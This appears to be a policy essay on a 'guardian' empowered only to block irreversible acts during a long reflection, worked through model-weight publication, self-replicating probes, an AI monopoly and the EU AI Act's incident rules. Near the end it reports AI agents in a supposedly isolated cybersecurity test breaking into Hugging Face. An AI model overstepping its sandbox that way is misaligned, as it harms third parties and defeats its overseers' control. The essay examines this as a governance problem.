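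A long reflection would fail if one government or company took an irreversible step before the thinking was done, so somebody would need the power to block such a step. Suppose a guardian had only that power. It could not raise taxes, tell people what to build or choose the future they ought to want.

Two good arguments support such a narrow power. Wrongly blocking an act usually delays people, whereas wrongly allowing one permanently removes their choice. And people who disagree about the best future might still agree to keep several futures possible. Ord suggested that humanity could best protect itself with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, though he did not propose this guardian. He was also wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because that might make people more likely to get stuck.

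### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea is a mistake. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a few dramatic decisions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. For example, millions of households bought cars, and shops, schools and suburbs moved to suit them, although no authority had decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car.

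Hanson wrote that preventing that kind of change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. He thought such coordination would deserve the name "world government". He also expected people to get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and it might last forever.

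Hanson quoted an earlier critic, Felix Stocker, who asked in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) whether humanity could remove the great risks without first making momentous and irreversible decisions about how to govern itself. According to the entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the need for such decisions may undermine Ord's sequence. If people have to give up some options to become safe, they must start choosing before they are safe.

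In July 2026 Ord answered Hanson in a discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a proposal for a similar waiting period. He said Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had suggested banning all new technology until the reflection ended. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building an AI far more capable than people or spreading humanity across the galaxy. People could take such a step once they had made the risk low or established that they could not avoid it. Some readers have understood the idea more broadly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, for example, describes a period in which mankind avoids "any irreversible decisions".

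Ord's reply addresses the complaint that the reflection would freeze society, but not the problem of small choices that add up to irreversible change. A guardian that could block only identifiable acts would have had nothing to block as cars spread. The New South Wales extinction test has the same weakness when many landowners each remove a few plants. If the guardian could also control accumulated change, it would become the government Hanson fears. A narrow guardian therefore has to let some irreversible change happen. In an article that MichaelA quotes, the researcher Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, rather than from deliberate choices by careful people. If he is right, the guardian would miss some of the worst cases.

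Hanson accepted that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" before especially important actions. A narrow guardian would do something close to this, so much of the disagreement is about whether the guardian would stay narrow.

### A mandate built from legal parts

Wording from environmental law could help keep the guardian's blocking power narrow. Judges and legislators wrote these rules for dams, leases and antennas, so applying them to a guardian is an inference from the legal record, not a proposal by Ord or MacAskill. Only the time limit on a pause has more direct support, since MacAskill has argued for short, renewable pauses.

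| Part of the mandate | Rule for the guardian | Legal model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and period | Identify choices that people had just before the act and could not recover within fifty years | Definitions of irreversible harm |
| Power to refuse | Ask whether anyone could still stop the next step | Rulings on oil leases |
| Foreclosed alternatives | Ask whether the act would rule out a safer way to achieve its purpose | Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act |
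| Seriousness | Ignore losses that would not affect a large part of humanity, now or later | The French charter's "seriously and irreversibly" |
| Burden of proof | Require credible evidence of a threat, then ask the proponent to show that it is negligible | *Telstra* |
| Notice | Require ninety days' notice before anyone takes a step that would settle the matter | The Washington golf course order |
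| End of the pause | Name the question to be answered, and lift the pause once there is an answer or after six months, unless a separate body renews it | Preliminary injunctions |

The guardian could block an act only if the loss was serious and people could not recover from it within the period. It would also have to find either that nobody could refuse the next step or that the act would rule out a safer alternative. The numbers are only illustrations.

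The recovery period should depend on how long people could reasonably be expected to live with a loss, which has little to do with how long the philosophers need. Their reflection could last 10,000 years, but allowing more than fifty years for recovery would make fewer losses count as irreversible. The loss of the four-hundred-year-old trees would count as reversible if the guardian allowed a thousand years, because they would grow back in that time. If it allowed 10,000 years, even a dictatorship that lasted for three centuries would count as reversible.

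The baseline also needs a condition that the guardian count a choice as recoverable only if people could regain it without the consent of whoever benefited from the act. Environmental law rarely has to spell this out, because a wetland can't resist being restored. The guardian needs it for cases such as a ruler who gains power and then objects to giving it back.

The burden of proof would work as it did in *Telstra*, the case about the antennas in Sydney, with one exception. *Telstra* requires the decision-maker to assume that the damage will occur unless the proponent shows that the threat is negligible. As the examples of the bird and the moth showed, this assumption gives bad results when refusing also risks an irreversible loss. In those cases the guardian should instead estimate both risks and compare them.

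Notice has to come early enough for somebody to act on it, as the felled trees at the golf course showed. The guardian could publish a list of acts that always require notice, as England lists its irreplaceable habitats, and apply general criteria to acts not on the list.

The time limit is partly MacAskill's idea. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he imagined the leading country in AI pausing its most advanced work for a month, after which its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later several more. A month is politically easier to agree on than a century, and the leaders would make each decision with the latest information. But a commenter, Jacob Watts, pointed out that another of MacAskill's examples, a series of ever longer temporary constitutions, could equally describe a world gradually locking itself in. A pause is less likely to become permanent out of habit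 if a body other than the guardian has to approve each renewal and give a fresh reason for it.

### Publishing a model's weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and a suitable computer can run and alter the model. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws and planning biological experiments. While the company keeps the weights private, it can cut off a customer who misuses the model. Once it publishes them, neither the company nor any government can recall every copy. Publication is therefore a clearer loss of the power to refuse than an oil lease, which a government can at least buy back.

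It is less clear that people would lose anything important for fifty years. Programmers would fix the security flaws, and newer models would soon make this one obsolete. If a rival had already published an equally capable model, this company's decision would change little. But a disease that somebody designed with the model's help would not become obsolete along with the model. So although the copies are permanent, whether the harm is permanent depends on what people do with them before everyone else adapts.

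Publishing the weights would rule out the safer alternative of giving vetted users access first and extending it in stages. But keeping them secret could close options too, because it would leave one company in control of a powerful tool. Publication would remove that company's control, which may protect everyone else's. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) mentions publishing models as one way for a project that controlled extremely capable AI to give power back to outsiders.

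A temporary pause suits this case because the main question is factual. In six months, outside testers could find out how much the model helps people with little training and whether strangers could remove its safeguards. If the testers found no serious danger, the guardian would have to let the company publish. However, the ninety-day notice rule would work only for deliberate publication, and would not help if someone stole the weights.

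### Launching self-replicating probes

Suppose another company wants to send probes to nearby stars. Each probe would mine asteroids, build copies of itself and send the copies on to other stars. According to Forethought, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so whoever sends the first probes could decide how much of the universe gets used.

People who regretted launching a probe would have trouble catching it. If the probe traveled at 10% of the speed of light and a second one followed fifty years later at 11%, the second would need 500 years to overtake the first, about 55 light-years from Earth. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, so the first probe could have reached it after 42 years and begun copying itself before the second was launched.

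The company might try to keep the power to refuse further copies by designing each probe to wait for a coded command from Earth before making one. That would resemble an oil lease that forbids all use of the surface until the government agrees. The lease works because a court can enforce it against a company nearby. Nobody could enforce the command rule at another star, and the rule would have to survive in every copy for centuries. The guardian could reasonably ask for strong evidence that the rule would survive.

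It is harder to judge whether the harm is serious. The launch might not hurt anyone alive today, and if the other planets are lifeless, it might never hurt anyone there. The loss would fall on later generations, who could no longer decide to leave those places alone or share them in some other way. NEPA and the French constitutional ruling on nuclear waste both recognize this kind of interest, but neither addresses anything so large or distant.

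No test would answer the question of who may settle the galaxy, so a pause would not resolve it. Forethought's suggestion is better. New space laws could ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. Under the draft mandate, a single research probe that could not copy itself would need no permission.

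### Granting a ten-year monopoly

Suppose a legislature thinks competition between AI companies has become dangerous, so it gives one company the exclusive right to build the most capable systems for ten years. Under the law, the legislature may repeal the grant at any time by an ordinary majority, without paying compensation. A judge who looked only at this wording would find the grant much easier to reverse than an oil lease, and would find no commitment.

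MacAskill describes how a temporary advantage of this kind could become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are secure for only ten years, but they use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. The leaders would not need a plan to rule forever, and the point of no return could come long before anyone had the means to rule that long.

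The company could follow a similar path. Its rivals would lose their engineers and sell their computers. Government departments would start to depend on its systems to collect taxes or run the army, and legislators might ask those same systems whether repeal was wise. In the eighth year the legislature could still vote to end the monopoly, but by then nobody else might be able to do the work or make the company obey. Forethought considers it plausible that extremely capable AI would soon do more than 99% of the economy's work. If so, the company would be much harder to replace than an ordinary monopolist.

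MacAskill's example is a thought experiment that describes a mechanism, not actual cases. Most commercial monopolies end. When a drug patent expires, for example, other manufacturers usually enter the market because they still know how to make pills. But his account is detailed enough to meet a plausibility test, so the legislature would have to explain why this monopoly would be more like a patent than like his world government.

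Refusing the grant could also be dangerous. Forethought notes that a country or coalition with a clear lead could afford to slow down at the riskiest moments, while close competitors might not dare to. It also warns that a single very powerful project would make autocracy more likely. The guardian would have to compare the possible permanent loss from granting with the possible permanent loss from refusing.

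The guardian could suggest an option between the full monopoly and no monopoly, much as wildlife experts suggest alternatives under the Endangered Species Act. For example, it could announce that it would not block a two-year grant under which rivals kept their computers and a public body held a working copy of the model. The legislature could also write triggers into the law that ended the grant automatically if, for example, the company refused an inspection. The guardian would not be ordering anyone to adopt these terms, but a body with a veto can come close to writing the law if it rejects every other version.

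### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Weights | Probes | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people recover their choices within fifty years? | Not control of the copies, but perhaps everything else | No, once the probes start copying | Uncertain |
| Could anyone refuse the next step? | No | Only if the command system works | Yes in law, perhaps not in practice |
| Would the act rule out a safer alternative? | Yes, staged access | Yes, settlement by agreement | Yes, if the rivals disappear |
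| Is the loss serious enough? | Depends on the model | Yes, if future generations count | Yes, if AI dominates the economy |
| Could a pause answer the question? | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Likely decision | Pause for testing | Block until there is an agreement | Block this version, accept a shorter one |

The tests differ most on the monopoly. If the guardian applied only the power-to-refuse test, it would stop a company from publishing model weights but let a legislature create the monopoly, which could do humanity far more harm. If it considered only whether an act forecloses alternatives, it could object to almost any major policy, because every large decision rules something out.

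American judges faced a smaller version of this problem. In the case about painted trees, they asked whether the Forest Service could still change its mind, and in the whaling case they also asked whether officials were still willing to. A guardian could take a middle course by asking who would have the practical power to reverse a decision on a particular date. The legislature would have to show who could end the monopoly in its eighth year, and with what staff, computers and legal authority. If it could not show this, the guardian would treat the right of repeal as worthless. The answer would still be a forecast, but outsiders could check it more easily than a claim about momentum.

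### Who could overrule the guardian?

The analogy with environmental law is weakest on control, because courts work within a system that can correct them. When the Supreme Court stopped Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam. After opponents used NEPA to halt projects, Congress barred judges from enjoining authorizations on that ground. Environmentalists may regret both decisions, but voters who think a court has gone too far can turn to Congress.

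A guardian could not easily have the same relationship with a legislature. If the legislature could overrule it by an ordinary vote, the guardian could not stop the legislature from granting the monopoly. If nobody could overrule it, creating the guardian would be the kind of irreversible commitment it was supposed to prevent. Dai hopes to preserve the conditions in which people have slowly improved their morality and philosophy, and to give nobody and nothing "the power to permanently derail such progress", but a guardian that nobody could overrule could have that power.

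The problem would be worse if the guardian were an AI. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable intellects. He sets out necessary conditions for an authority much more capable than the people it governs, under six headings: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity and institutional resilience. Corrigibility, others' ability to correct the authority, is the most relevant to a guardian. Legislators can read a judgment and decide whether its reasoning is sound, but they might have a formal right to reverse a superintelligent guardian and still be unable to tell when they should use it.

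An expiry date would help. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless reauthorized, perhaps after twenty years, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen. Its modern example is Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, which governments created under interim agreements. They began to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

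An expiry date would also answer Hanson's worry about a small group with a veto. If the guardian needed a new vote to continue, a minority that wanted the reflection to last forever could not veto its end. But a minority could then end it too early by blocking renewal, and a company that wanted to launch its probes could wait for the term to run out. Forethought wants a reflective society that nobody can easily overturn, which is hard to reconcile with frequent renewal. Having separate bodies renew the rules on space and on AI in different years might reduce the danger, because one bad vote would not remove every protection.

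### A baseline for politics

Political baselines are also harder to specify than ecological ones. An English planner can use old maps to find out whether a wood existed in 1600, and a biologist can count orchids. People largely agree about which changes would be worse, because few want the orchid to die out. Nobody can produce a similar map of humanity's choices, and people disagree about which choices deserve protection.

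The present is the obvious baseline, but using it could entrench existing injustices. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one participant floated the idea of committing to humanity's values as of 2026, so that later generations could not stray too far from them. The same participant noted that earlier civilizations would have used such a rule to preserve the obedience of wives to their husbands. A baseline that protected today's distribution of power could similarly keep a dictator in office, because his removal would probably be irreversible.

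The guardian could instead protect a short list of abilities, such as the ability to replace a government, publish a criticism, leave a country or start a rival company. This would be closer to England's list of habitats than to a general test of irreversibility, and it would let institutions change as long as people kept those abilities. Somebody would still have to choose the list, and a government that had never allowed elections might reject the first item. Environmental treaties avoid some of this conflict because states with very different political systems can share an interest in preserving fish stocks.

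### When blocking closes options

Events continue while the guardian considers a case, so a veto does not keep everything as it is. If the guardian blocks a company from publishing model weights, the companies that already have the best models may pull further ahead. If it delays a system that could detect engineered diseases, an outbreak may happen first. Ord's approach would still let people take a risky step once they knew that they could not avoid the risk, and the guardian's mandate should allow for such cases too.

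The guardian could be required to apply its own tests to every order it issues. It would have to state in writing which options the block might close, who could lift the block, and whether the delay could do serious damage that nobody could repair within fifty years. This extends Steel's consistency rule, under which a precaution must not create the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The requirement would add work to urgent decisions, and an official inclined to block could still underestimate the harm from delay. But the body responsible for renewals could later compare the written estimate with what happened.

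Stocker's criticism applies to the guardian as a whole. The governments that set it up would have to decide who appoints its members, who enforces its orders and what happens to a country that refuses to join. Some of those decisions would be very hard to undo. An agreement that covered only a few acts and expired early would reduce the harm a bad decision could do, but not eliminate it.

### Events that outrun review

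All these tests assume that somebody proposes an act and waits for an answer, but AI systems can do a great deal of damage without doing either. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated.

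The intrusion did not close off humanity's future, but nobody could have reviewed it in advance because no person had proposed it. Ninety days' notice, or even the ten business days the judge required at the golf course, would have been useless. To prevent something similar, a regulator would have to act earlier, when the company decides how to isolate its agents and what will shut them down automatically. This resembles the oil-lease rulings, in which judges required the study earlier, by the last moment when the government could still say no.

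Running a test is usually reversible, so a guardian that could block only irreversible acts could not block it unless the guardian could also treat as irreversible any act that might set off an irreversible event too quickly for people to respond. That extension is reasonable, but it would let the guardian block a large amount of ordinary AI research. It would probably be better to leave routine safety rules to an ordinary regulator, whose decisions a legislature can change, and to reserve the guardian for the few cases in which a mistake would be permanent.

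### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

One AI law already uses the vocabulary of environmental treaties. The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident". The act lists four kinds:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
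- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The requirement of irreversibility applies only to infrastructure, where disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and this excludes a good deal. If an AI system caused a five-day national blackout and engineers then fully restored the grid, the company would not have to report the disruption under that heading, because it would be serious but not irreversible. The company would still have to report a death in a hospital that lost power, since indirect harm counts.

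The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible:

- somebody must rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialized equipment that is not readily available;
- water, soil or air is contaminated;
- essential records are lost, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them;
- a critical site, such as a power substation, is permanently disabled and would take years to repair or replace;
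- a satellite is destroyed, and a replacement would typically take years.

This is a much looser meaning than American land agencies give the word. If engineers could replace a substation in four years, those agencies would probably call the loss of service irretrievable, because the service would return. The Commission's reading is sensible for a reporting rule, since officials want to hear about a four-year gap in the power supply. It would be too loose for a guardian, which could use it to block anything that might break an expensive machine. The item on contamination does not mention time, so a spill that washed away in a week might qualify. For harm to the environment itself, the draft borrows factors from the EU's environmental crime directive, including the original condition of the place and the duration and reversibility of the damage.

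The deadlines are more useful as a model. A company normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died, but only two for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The European Commission recognized that a company may not know within two days whether the damage is permanent. Under its draft, the company would send an initial report anyway. A guardian could use the same approach for a very short emergency pause, which it would have to justify or lift once it knew more.

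The company must also investigate the incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but all these duties begin only after the incident has happened. When the European Commission published the draft, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law has since moved the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

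Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting template. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the template repeats the phrase "serious and irreversible" and the two-day limit for infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. If irreversibility alone set the deadlines, the theft would have the shorter one, because engineers can eventually replace a substation but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model.
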